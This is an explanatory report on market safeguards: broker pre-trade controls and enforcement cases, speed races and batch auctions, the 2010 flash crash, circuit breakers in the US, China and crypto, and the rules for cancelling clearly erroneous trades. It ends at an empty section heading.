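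The Prudential Regulation Authority had been raising concerns about Citigroup's controls since April 2018, and a botched order cost the firm $2.7 million that May. In June 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors tested 19 controls, 16 of them manual, on the trading business involved in the 2022 accident. They judged that four were badly designed but that all 19 were operating effectively. Like Knight's compliance department, they concentrated on existing controls, which did not include the one that mattered in the accident. The regulator also faulted the firm for testing each system separately, which could not show what would happen to a bad order as it passed through all of them.

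### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

American cases since then show that a broker can have every required check and still get little protection from them. On 10 January 2025, the SEC settled with Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025), the firm nearly always gave certain customers a credit limit of $1 billion, whatever their finances. It also did not add up each customer's orders, so a customer who had already traded $900 million could place another order for $125 million and the system would execute it. Liquidnet had known about this since at least 2020 but did not fix it until early 2023. Its chief executive still certified compliance in 2020 and 2023, but signed no certification in 2021 or 2022.

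No customer appears to have exceeded a limit, so the SEC acted against Liquidnet without waiting for an accident. The penalty also covered failures to protect customers' confidential information (Reuters, *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges*, 2025).

At UBS Securities, staff released an order that an automated check had paused. Cboe's *Letter of Consent*, a settlement with one of the exchanges that Cboe operates, concerns an order of 7 March 2025 for 100,000 warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The lowest offer was 4.1 cents, so the whole order should have cost about $4,100. UBS's software paused it because it was large compared with normal trading. The firm had designed its system so that an order released by staff after such a pause skipped all the later checks. The price bands that keep most American shares near their recent prices do not cover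 warrants, and the price went above $4,500 for a single warrant.

The software set a maximum price for each of the smaller orders into which it split the purchase, but it based each maximum on the current market price, which its own buying had just pushed up. If each purchase could go 5% above the last price, the price after *n* purchases could be 1.05^*n* times where it began, and about 240 purchases would be enough to turn 4.1 cents into $4,500. A limit based on the price when the customer's order arrived would have stopped this within the first one or two purchases. UBS had a tool that let staff set such a fixed ceiling, but did not require them to use it.

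The exchanges cancelled the trades. UBS settled without admitting or denying a violation, and Cboe dates the settlement to 5 August 2026. The fine was $15,000, with another $15,000 for a sister exchange. Together, the two fines were a quarter of the $120,000 UBS had paid in 2021 over similar failings.

In 2026, TD Securities settled a longer-running case inherited from Cowen, a broker it had absorbed. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that one check stopped an order only if it exceeded 500% of a stock's average daily volume. In a stock that trades a million shares a day, an order for almost five million would pass. The firm later lowered the limit to 30%. When Cowen settled with four regulatory bodies over the same check in September 2023, it said it had fixed the problem or was fixing it, but the problem remained. The faults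 lasted from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The fines totaled $225,000.

Jakubowski (2026), in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*, reported in November that Britain's FCA had told wholesale banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding unintended positions and gaps in monitoring.

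The market access rule lets firms set their own limits, and in these cases those limits were often the weak point. Regulators could question a $1 billion default or a 500% threshold without understanding the broker's software. They would only need to ask each year for a list of the limits and a record of who overrode them. This would cost much less than an investigation, and it could happen before an accident.

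### Rules that slow everyone

Exchanges can also reduce the advantage of speed for all traders at once, with the aim of making it less profitable to be slightly faster than everybody else. This is not meant to give supervisors time to intervene. Even if every exchange had traded only once every tenth of a second, Citigroup's orders would have gone through about 8,300 rounds of trading before the trader cancelled them.

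Being slightly faster is profitable because prices in different places move together. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in an S&P 500 index fund for $100.00. S&P 500 futures then jump in Chicago, so the shares are now worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while others try to buy at the old price, and the exchange processes whichever message arrives first. If *N* equally fast firms react, including the one that made the offer, that firm loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, or five times in six when *N* is 6. It recovers the expected loss by quoting worse prices to everyone.

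Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied this pair of markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. The typical opportunity shortened from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Spending on speed had affected who earned that profit but not its size.

They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. The order of arrival within the interval would not matter, so rivals for the $100.00 offer would have to outbid each other, and most of the five cents would go to the seller. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than the rest would benefit only if the news broke in the last thousandth of the interval.

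The exchange IEX, which the SEC approved in 2016, uses a delay instead. Incoming orders pass through about 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX watches prices on other exchanges and adjusts certain orders without any delay, mainly those whose price follows the market, so the outdated price is gone by the time a fast trader's order emerges from the coil. An ordinary order at a fixed price gets much less help, because the message to cancel it also has to pass through the coil.

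### How much the races cost

Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race between trading firms. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the London Stock Exchange's record of every message it received, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. It covered about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, for the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. They counted a race when several firms competed for the same stock at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

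Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race per minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average prize was only half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move being one tick. But together the races worked like a tax of about 0.5 basis points on trading, or 50p on a £10,000 trade. The paper estimates that ending them would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

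If a race is over in 10 millionths of a second, a pre-trade check that takes two or three millionths can make a trading firm lose. This gives the firm a reason to keep its checks few and simple. Earlier firms had a similar reason to want naked access. Batch auctions would largely remove this incentive.

A charge of 50p on £10,000 is very small, and investors may have gained more than that from fast traders. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) found that automation on the New York Stock Exchange narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, at least in large stocks. But this benefit came from computers replacing people, and algorithms could trade in batch auctions too, so it does not show that the last few millionths of a second are worth anything to investors. The 17% figure also calls for some caution, because it was calculated from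 one exchange's continuous trading in 2015, not observed in a market that had switched to batch auctions.

Slower trading could also make it riskier to offer shares for sale. A firm that sells in one market often buys a matching position in another immediately, and it may quote worse prices if it has to wait for the next auction. A tenth of a second is a short wait, and the problem would mostly disappear if all the markets held their auctions at the same time, but it is more serious for an exchange that changes alone. In March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange moved the other way, from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading, although its interval was 50 times as long as the one Budish and colleagues suggest.

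Critics can fairly ask why exchanges have not widely adopted batch auctions if investors would gain so much. Budish, Lee and Shim argue in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* that exchanges earn money from the race for speed by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. An exchange that ended the race would lose that income, and its rivals could copy the design if it succeeded. IEX has won only a few per cent of American trading. If Budish, Lee and Shim are right, competition is unlikely to bring about batch auctions, and a regulator that wanted them would have to impose them on all exchanges together.

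## Automatic trading halts

Pre-trade controls check one firm's orders at a time, so they cannot prevent a crash in which many firms each trade within their limits. To limit such crashes, exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move by a set amount. In the formula *H* = *r* × *T*, a pause brings *r*, the rate of harm, close to zero while people respond. It does not shorten *T*, the time they need to do so.

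### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Staff at the CFTC and the SEC took until 30 September to publish their final findings, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes those findings at length and adds its own analysis of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 accounts.

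Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so its sales target rose as trading increased. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times what it had been earlier in the day.

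High-frequency traders were among the first buyers, but they hold positions only briefly and soon wanted to sell again. Kirilenko and colleagues put 16 accounts in this group. Together the accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the fund's order. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time, which spread the fall to the stock market.

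Between 2:41 and 2:44 the futures fell about 3%. The final findings, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, describe what followed as a game of "hot potato". High-frequency traders were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program measured only volume, so it could not distinguish this trading from real demand.

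By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues describe the fast traders' role in the crash differently in different versions of their paper. In the 2014 version, they conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could and by selling about 2,000 contracts just when buyers were scarce. In the published version, they emphasise that the fast traders traded much as they had on the three previous days. Both can be true, since a strategy that does little damage in a calm market can do a lot in a falling one. But a supervisor watching those 16 accounts for unusual behaviour would have found little to act on. Years later, American authorities charged a London trader over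 the crash.

### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic suspended trading in the E-mini. It protects against a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are investors' instructions to a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. If the CME's software calculates that a trade would set off a chain of these orders and move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or roughly half a per cent, it stops all trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, as it does at the beginning of each day.

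Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price steadied and then rose 6.4% in 23 minutes.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and had about 40,000 left to sell. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports that it kept selling as the price recovered and finished at around 2:51. The market therefore absorbed more of its contracts in the six minutes after the pause than in the 13 minutes before it, even as the price rose. The seller had not changed its behaviour, so the difference must have come from the buyers. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to make a decision, but it is a long time for a trading program, and the auction let buyers return together instead of one by one into a falling market. Some of them might have come anyway because the price was low, which nobody can rule out from a single case, although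 the same safeguard had also paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of 2008.

The stock exchanges had no common way to pause trading in a single stock. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in stocks that moved too far, while other exchanges did not. The CFTC and SEC considered whether this made matters worse by sending orders to exchanges with fewer buyers. Opinions differed, and some thought the slowdown had helped. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 p.m. price. A few traded at one cent because the only bids left were "stub quotes", which market makers post to meet a duty to offer a price and do not expect anyone to accept.

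Some of these securities kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. Many were small investors whose stop-loss orders had been triggered. The exchanges later cancelled all these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### Why the market-wide breaker did not trigger

American exchanges introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. In 2010 its first level was a 10% fall in the Dow, but that level applied only until 2:30 p.m. In the flash crash the Dow fell about 9%, and the fund started selling at 2:32. By then only a 20% fall would have stopped trading, and it would have closed the market for the rest of the day.

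The high threshold was a reaction to an earlier one that had been too low. The history is in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator FINRA and industry advisers. The original rule had thresholds of 250 and 400 points on the Dow, which were falls of 12% and 19% in 1988. As the Dow rose, the same thresholds represented smaller percentage falls. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but by 27 October of that year a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%.

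The breaker triggered for the first time that afternoon, at 2:36. Trading restarted half an hour later, but the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, triggering a second halt that closed the market for the day. SEC staff later found little evidence that the market had been short of buyers, and noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to halt trading in the next emergency.

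A pre-commitment rule can therefore become stricter or looser while its wording stays the same. Setting thresholds as percentages solves the particular problem of 1997, but someone still has to choose the percentages based on very few past crashes.

### The two mechanisms now in force

After the flash crash, the exchanges lowered the thresholds for a market-wide halt to 7%, 13% and 20% and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. A computer system compares the index with the previous day's close every second and triggers halts without needing an official's approval. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market until the next day.

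The second mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), applies to individual stocks. It sets a price band for each stock around its recent average price. The SEC approved the LULD Plan as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40.00, the reference price, over the past five minutes. The band for a large company is 5% on either side, so nobody can trade the shares below $38.00 or above $42.00. At 11:00:00 a faulty program sends a flood of sell orders and uses up every bid above $38.00. The cheapest shares on offer then cost exactly $38.00, which puts the stock in a "limit state". Trading continues if buyers take all those shares, or the sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds. Otherwise, at 11:00:15, the company's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

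Stocks of smaller companies have 10% bands, and stocks priced at $3 or less have wider bands. The 5% bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

Because the reference price follows the market, a price band reacts to the speed of a fall rather than its total size. A stock that falls steadily by 1% a minute trades about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or perhaps 4% if the average is slow to update. It could therefore lose 45% of its value in an hour without triggering a trading pause. This gap is less serious because a slow fall also gives people time to intervene. The market-wide breaker instead reacts to the total fall since the previous close, however long it took.

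On 24 August 2015 the price bands caused too many pauses. Fears about the Chinese economy had set off a worldwide sell-off, and American markets opened in turmoil. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) found that 302 of the 1,569 American exchange-traded funds, almost a fifth, had at least one pause.

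Such a fund normally trades close to the value of its holdings, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They cannot do this safely if some of the holdings have not opened or are paused. The fund's price can then fall well below the value of its holdings and reach its own band, so pauses can spread from one security to another. The SEC's preliminary review, as reported by The TRADE, found that opening procedures and trading rules had worsened the volatility.

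### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker (MWCB) in its present form first halted trading at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and did so four times in eight trading days, according to the MWCB Working Group. Market falls trigger it, measured from the previous day's close.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
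| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The automatic halts worked well. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options, and all the shares in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weakest part was the halt in futures trading, which depended on people. The CME did not receive the automatic halt message, so its staff waited on a conference call for the New York Stock Exchange to announce each halt and then stopped the futures by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during these delays.

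The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices moved less from second to second after each reopening, and the opening and reopening auctions together attracted about as many shares as on an ordinary day in January. The group recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause. However, the group included the exchanges that run the circuit breaker, and nobody can observe how those mornings would have gone without a halt.

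Other research is broadly favourable but more mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, also reports in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* that the halts worked.

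On all four days the market's loss grew past 7% after it reopened, whereas the E-mini did not fall further after its pause in 2010. The flash crash was mainly a shortage of buyers, and a pause gave them time to return. In March 2020 prices fell because investors had learned that a pandemic would shut down much of the economy. A 15-minute halt could give them time to read the news, check their positions and find money to buy with, but it could not restore the value the shares had lost. Prices sometimes rose sharply when governments acted. The S&P 500 gained 6% on 17 March, after the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the White House supported payments to individuals.

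An advisory committee to the CFTC and SEC had anticipated this difference. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after a major news event.

After the halts, in October 2020, the CME began reopening stock index futures five minutes before shares, to give share traders a recent price to go by. At the end of the breaker's trial period, the New York Stock Exchange proposed that exchanges take part in regular tests and report to the regulator on every halt, according to a 2022 SEC release. On 4 April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, the market fell about 6%, which was not enough to trigger the breaker.

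### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's experience was much worse. Its main stock index lost 45% between June and August 2015, and regulators responded with a market-wide circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached −5% at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day. Within seven minutes of trading resuming after the halt, the index reached −7% and the market closed. On 7 January it reached −5% at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and, after another halt, −7% at 9:58. Investors had been able to trade for less than a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next morning. By then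 the market had lost more than a tenth of its value.

The Chinese circuit breaker repeated the two faults that SEC staff had found in the American one of 1997. Its thresholds were low for such a volatile market, and they were close together. Once the first halt ended, the index was two percentage points from a closure that would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. An investor who might need cash that afternoon had good reason to sell at once, even without any new information about Chinese companies.

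Jian and colleagues find no major economic news in those four days that would explain the falls. But investors who had lived through the previous summer had reason to be nervous even without such news, so the falls can't simply be blamed on the breaker alone. The breaker clearly failed to calm them, though. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude that the halts made the market slower to find a new price level and contributed to volatility.

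### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the trading that triggers it. It matters beyond stock markets because any automatic stop that people can see coming gives them a reason to act before it.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which the effect appears even though investors have plenty of information and no one is large enough to move the market alone. The draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) sets out how it works. There are two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other about what the shares will eventually pay. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. Without a circuit breaker, the price *P* lies between the optimists' valuation *O* and the pessimists' valuation *Q*, and depends on the optimists' share *w* of total wealth:

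1/*P* = *w*/*O* + (1 − *w*)/*Q*

Suppose the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth. The price is then about $98.

An optimist with borrowed money can normally sell some shares when bad news arrives. If a rule closes the market for the rest of the day once the price falls far enough, the optimist can't sell after the closure and could end up owing more than the shares are worth. Optimists will therefore sell all the shares they hold on borrowed money to the pessimists before the market closes. The pessimists will pay no more than their own valuation, so the price is $90 when the market closes, even though they own only a fifth of the wealth.

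The threat of a closure also affects prices earlier in the day. As the price nears the threshold, a closure becomes more likely, so optimists start repaying their loans and selling shares. This lowers the price further and makes a closure even more likely. If the two groups were equally wealthy, the price without a breaker would be about $95, and the drop to $90 would be smaller. In the model, then, a breaker oddly disturbs the market most when pessimists are few.

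According to the draft, regulators who rely on price records from before a breaker existed will underestimate how often the market will reach a given threshold once the breaker is in place, and may set the threshold too tight. A tight breaker reduces the number of days with extremely large price swings but increases the number with medium ones. The published paper finds that a breaker tends to leave investors better off overall if they trade mainly out of irrational speculation, and worse off if they trade mainly to share risk.

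Chen and colleagues tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey summarises their results in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp drops became more likely. These results fit the model but do not prove it, because a market two percentage points from a 7% breaker has already fallen 5%, and markets tend to be volatile on such days anyway.

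Jian and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing the four days China's circuit breaker was in force with an earlier period in which the index fell far enough to have triggered it, had it existed. They used second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but neither the chance of a further fall nor ordinary volatility increased. In the earlier period, distance from the same level had no significant effect on jumps. More investors also wanted to trade immediately as a halt approached, while the supply of waiting orders did not grow to match. This is the best evidence for the magnet effect, although it comes from only two days with halts.

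*The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite for another Chinese rule, which limits the prices of single stocks. It finds that trading calms as a stock's price nears its limit. The two findings are compatible because the rules restrict investors to different degrees. A limit on one stock forbids trades beyond a certain price but allows trading within the limit, and an investor who needs cash can sell something else. China's 7% rule closed the entire market, as the circuit breaker does in Chen and colleagues' model.

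The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries and found that prices moved faster as a halt approached. But trading volume usually fell, contrary to the prediction that traders would rush to trade. Global Trading reports that the World Federation of Exchanges' study also found that traders held back just before the American halts.

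The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It reasoned that neither threshold seemed to attract the index, which kept falling after the 7% halts, stopped short of 13%, and on 11 March fell no further than 6.07%. The argument is weak because the effect concerns how quickly the market approaches a threshold, and only the halt of 18 March followed a gradual fall. On the other three days with halts, there was almost no approach to study. On 16 March, for example, the index was already past 7% one second after the opening.

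The effect is probably real but depends on the design. It should be strongest when an ordinary bad day can reach the threshold and the closure is long, as in China, and weak when only a rare fall triggers a halt and trading stops for 15 minutes. Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider in more volatile markets, and that regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown as the S&P 500 approached the threshold in March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

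Stop Logic already comes close to this idea, because it responds to an imminent chain of stop-loss orders rather than the size of the day's fall. Traders also have less reason to rush to trade before a five-second pause. Another theoretical paper, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, finds that a trigger based on volatility pulls the price toward it less strongly than one based on the price level. But such a rule is harder for investors to understand and for exchanges to coordinate, whereas anyone can check a percentage fall.

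### A market without common halts

Cryptocurrency exchanges show how a crash can unfold when no common halt exists. Most of their trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that never expire and let a trader bet on a coin's price without owning it. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) puts 2024 trading in these contracts on centralised exchanges at about $58.5 trillion, more than three times the trading in the coins themselves.

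Traders often borrow heavily. A trader with $1,000 might hold a position worth $10,000, and a 10% fall would then wipe them out, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains. To avoid a loss it cannot collect, the exchange automatically sells the position before the trader's money runs out. This sale, called a liquidation, pushes the price down, which can use up another trader's money and cause another sale. If the exchange cannot sell at a price that covers the debt, it may resort to auto-deleveraging, forcibly closing the positions of traders who were profiting from the opposite bet.

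Such a chain reaction began on 10 October 2025, after news about American tariffs. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) dates its start to 20:50 UTC. The exchange Hyperliquid then closed about $2.05 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) describes the episode as concentrated between 21:16 and 21:21. Bitcoin, Ether and Solana fell by roughly 10% to 20%, and several less widely traded coins lost more than half their value. Binance, a much larger exchange, also forcibly closed winning positions.

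Falls of this size would have triggered at least one halt under the American stock market's rules. The forced closures were at their worst 26 minutes after they began, which is longer than a 15-minute pause. During a pause, traders could have added money to their accounts and buyers could have returned. Thinly traded coins fell much further than Bitcoin, which suggests that buyers were scarce, as they had been for the stocks that traded at a cent in 2010. But a halt would not have removed the tariffs, so part of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

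A halt would also have been harder to arrange and riskier than in the stock market. Crypto trades around the clock, so there is no previous close to measure from, although a rolling average like the one used for the price bands could replace it. If only one exchange stopped, sellers would go to the others, as some observers suspected happened when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in 2010. An exchange that suspends trading also suspends its own liquidations. If the price is 15% lower when it reopens, every trader who had holdings worth ten times their own money has lost more than they put in, and somebody else has to cover the difference.

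The exchanges' automatic rules kept the exchanges solvent, as their designers intended, but they did so by adding forced sales to a falling market.

Researchers have also had trouble reconstructing the crash. Hyperliquid's records are public, but Binance has stopped publishing data on individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven crypto crashes and calls this one the record, therefore infers the forced sales on Binance from other figures. After the flash crash, by contrast, government economists could trace every E-mini trade to an account.

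## Cancelling trades after a market break

A trading halt does not undo earlier trades, however absurd their prices. American stock exchanges can cancel some of those trades if they are clearly erroneous, meaning that a term such as the price, the number of shares or the name of the stock is obviously wrong. This review happens after the fact, but it usually takes hours instead of years, and it can put both sides back where they started.

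### How an exchange decides

The exchanges' rules are nearly identical. Under IEX's *Clearly Erroneous Rule*, only a member of the exchange, usually a broker, can request a review, so investors have to go through their broker. The request must arrive within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why the trade looks like a mistake. The exchange then notifies the other side of the trade. Exchange officials can also start a review themselves.

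An official compares the trade's price with a reference price, normally the stock's last trading price on any exchange before the disputed trade. A purchase qualifies if its price exceeded the reference price by at least the percentage listed below, and a sale qualifies if its price was lower than the reference price by at least that much.

| Reference price or type of event | Regular hours, if the stock has no price band | Before or after regular hours |
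|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If fewer than five stocks are involved, the official can also consider other circumstances, such as news about the company or a computer failure.

Suppose a stock last traded at $40.00. At 5:10 p.m., after the close, a broker's employee mistypes an order and the firm buys 1,000 shares at $44.00. The price is exactly 10% too high, which meets the threshold, so the broker has until 5:40 to file. The official generally decides within half an hour of the request, and always before regular trading starts the next day. If the official cancels the trade, the broker owes nothing and the seller keeps the shares. At $43.99, the trade would not have qualified, and the broker would have overpaid by $3,990.

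A firm that disagrees has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and two people from member firms unconnected with the trade. The panel usually rules the same day, and an unsuccessful appeal costs $500. When several exchanges rule together on a large number of trades, nobody can appeal, because traders need to know quickly which trades are final.

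### The 60% line of May 2010

After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011). Their rules then set the threshold for cancelling trades at 10% for events involving five or more stocks but allowed a higher one, and the exchanges chose 60% that day. If a stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for $16.00, the sale was cancelled and the investor got the share back. A sale at $16.01 stood, which left the investor with a loss of $23.99.

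A high threshold was defensible, since hardly anybody could mistake a price 60% away from the market for a real one. The worse problem was that the exchanges chose the percentage after traders had already made their gains and losses, so any choice would have favoured some of them. The exchange BATS later explained that agreeing on the percentage had also delayed the announcement. Hartford Business Journal's *Agencies consider new rules post-plunge* reports that SEC chair Mary Schapiro told a Senate panel, "You've got to provide certainty up front".

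That September the SEC (2010) approved the fixed thresholds for large events, 10% for 5 to 19 stocks and 30% for 20 or more. The exchanges also lost the power to cancel trades because of "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances". They could still cancel trades because of a computer failure, but only if it was in an exchange's own systems.

The exchanges kept some discretion in the largest events, where they could still choose the reference price and the period under review. Two firms told the SEC that this could defeat the purpose. The fund industry's trade body worried that someone could cause a bad trade in one more stock to push an event from the 10% category into the 30% one. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation. Knight Capital opposed fixed thresholds altogether and asked for an approach based on principles.

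### Knight's six stocks

Two years later, Knight's faulty software disrupted about 140 stocks, far more than the 20 needed for the 30% threshold to apply. The NYSE used each stock's opening price that day as the reference. According to a notice quoted by NPR (2012), it cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. Only six stocks had moved that far. For Wizzard Software, whose price had soared, Mondo Visione gives the cut-off as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60.

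The trades that stood included some in much larger companies. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that Harley-Davidson fell 12%, to $37.84, and Abercrombie & Fitch rose 9%. A sudden move of either size in a single stock would have exceeded the 5% threshold. A broker whose software disrupts 20 stocks therefore gets less relief than one whose software disrupts only one. This seems perverse from the broker's point of view, but a larger accident also leaves more people waiting to learn which of their trades are final.

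Knight asked the SEC for an exemption over the following weekend, without success. Its chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but that this was an error "by any definition", according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). In September, Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012) quotes Joyce arguing that a big mistake by a few people should not put a whole firm at risk. Schapiro answered that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

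Schapiro had the better argument. Cancelling all the trades would have taken money from people who had sold to Knight in good faith, some of whom had presumably already reinvested it. Joyce could fairly reply that the collapse of a large broker would also have hurt people who had done nothing wrong, but private investors rescued Knight without any change to the rules.

### Why price bands replaced most cancellations

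From 2013, price bands blocked many of the trades that exchanges would previously have had to cancel. But the bands did not match the cancellation rules. A stock over $50 could trade up to 5% or 10% from its recent average, depending on the company, while the exchange could cancel a trade as little as 3% from the last price. Traders therefore could not be sure that a trade within the band would stand.

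The exchanges removed this conflict on 1 October 2022. Trades made within the bands during regular hours now stand, with a few exceptions. SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq BX, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022) gives the exchange's reasons: traders wanted certainty, and blocking a bad trade protects them better than cancelling it. Blocking also prevents anyone from reselling shares or hedging on the strength of a trade that is later cancelled.

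The change made it more certain which trades would stand, but it weakened protection against moderate errors. Suppose the broker in the earlier example makes its mistake at 2 p.m. and pays $43.50 for a smaller company's stock, which has averaged $40 over the past five minutes. The stock's band reaches $44, so the trade stands. Before the change, the exchange could have cancelled a purchase at $42 or more.

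The exceptions cover cases in which the bands are missing or wrong. Exchanges can still review trades in securities that have no bands, such as the warrants for which UBS overpaid in 2025, and trades made while a technical fault makes the bands unavailable. They can also correct certain wrong reference prices. For example, if a company merges every ten of its $5 shares into one, each new share should be worth about $50. If the stock still opens at $5, the software will correctly calculate a band from $4.50 to $5.50, but around a price that is 90% too low. Officials can then use $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades.

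These rules do not appear to have changed since. IEX lists September 2022 as the date of its last amendment, and FINRA lists October 2022 for *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, the equivalent rule for off-exchange trades.

### The missing auctions of January 2023

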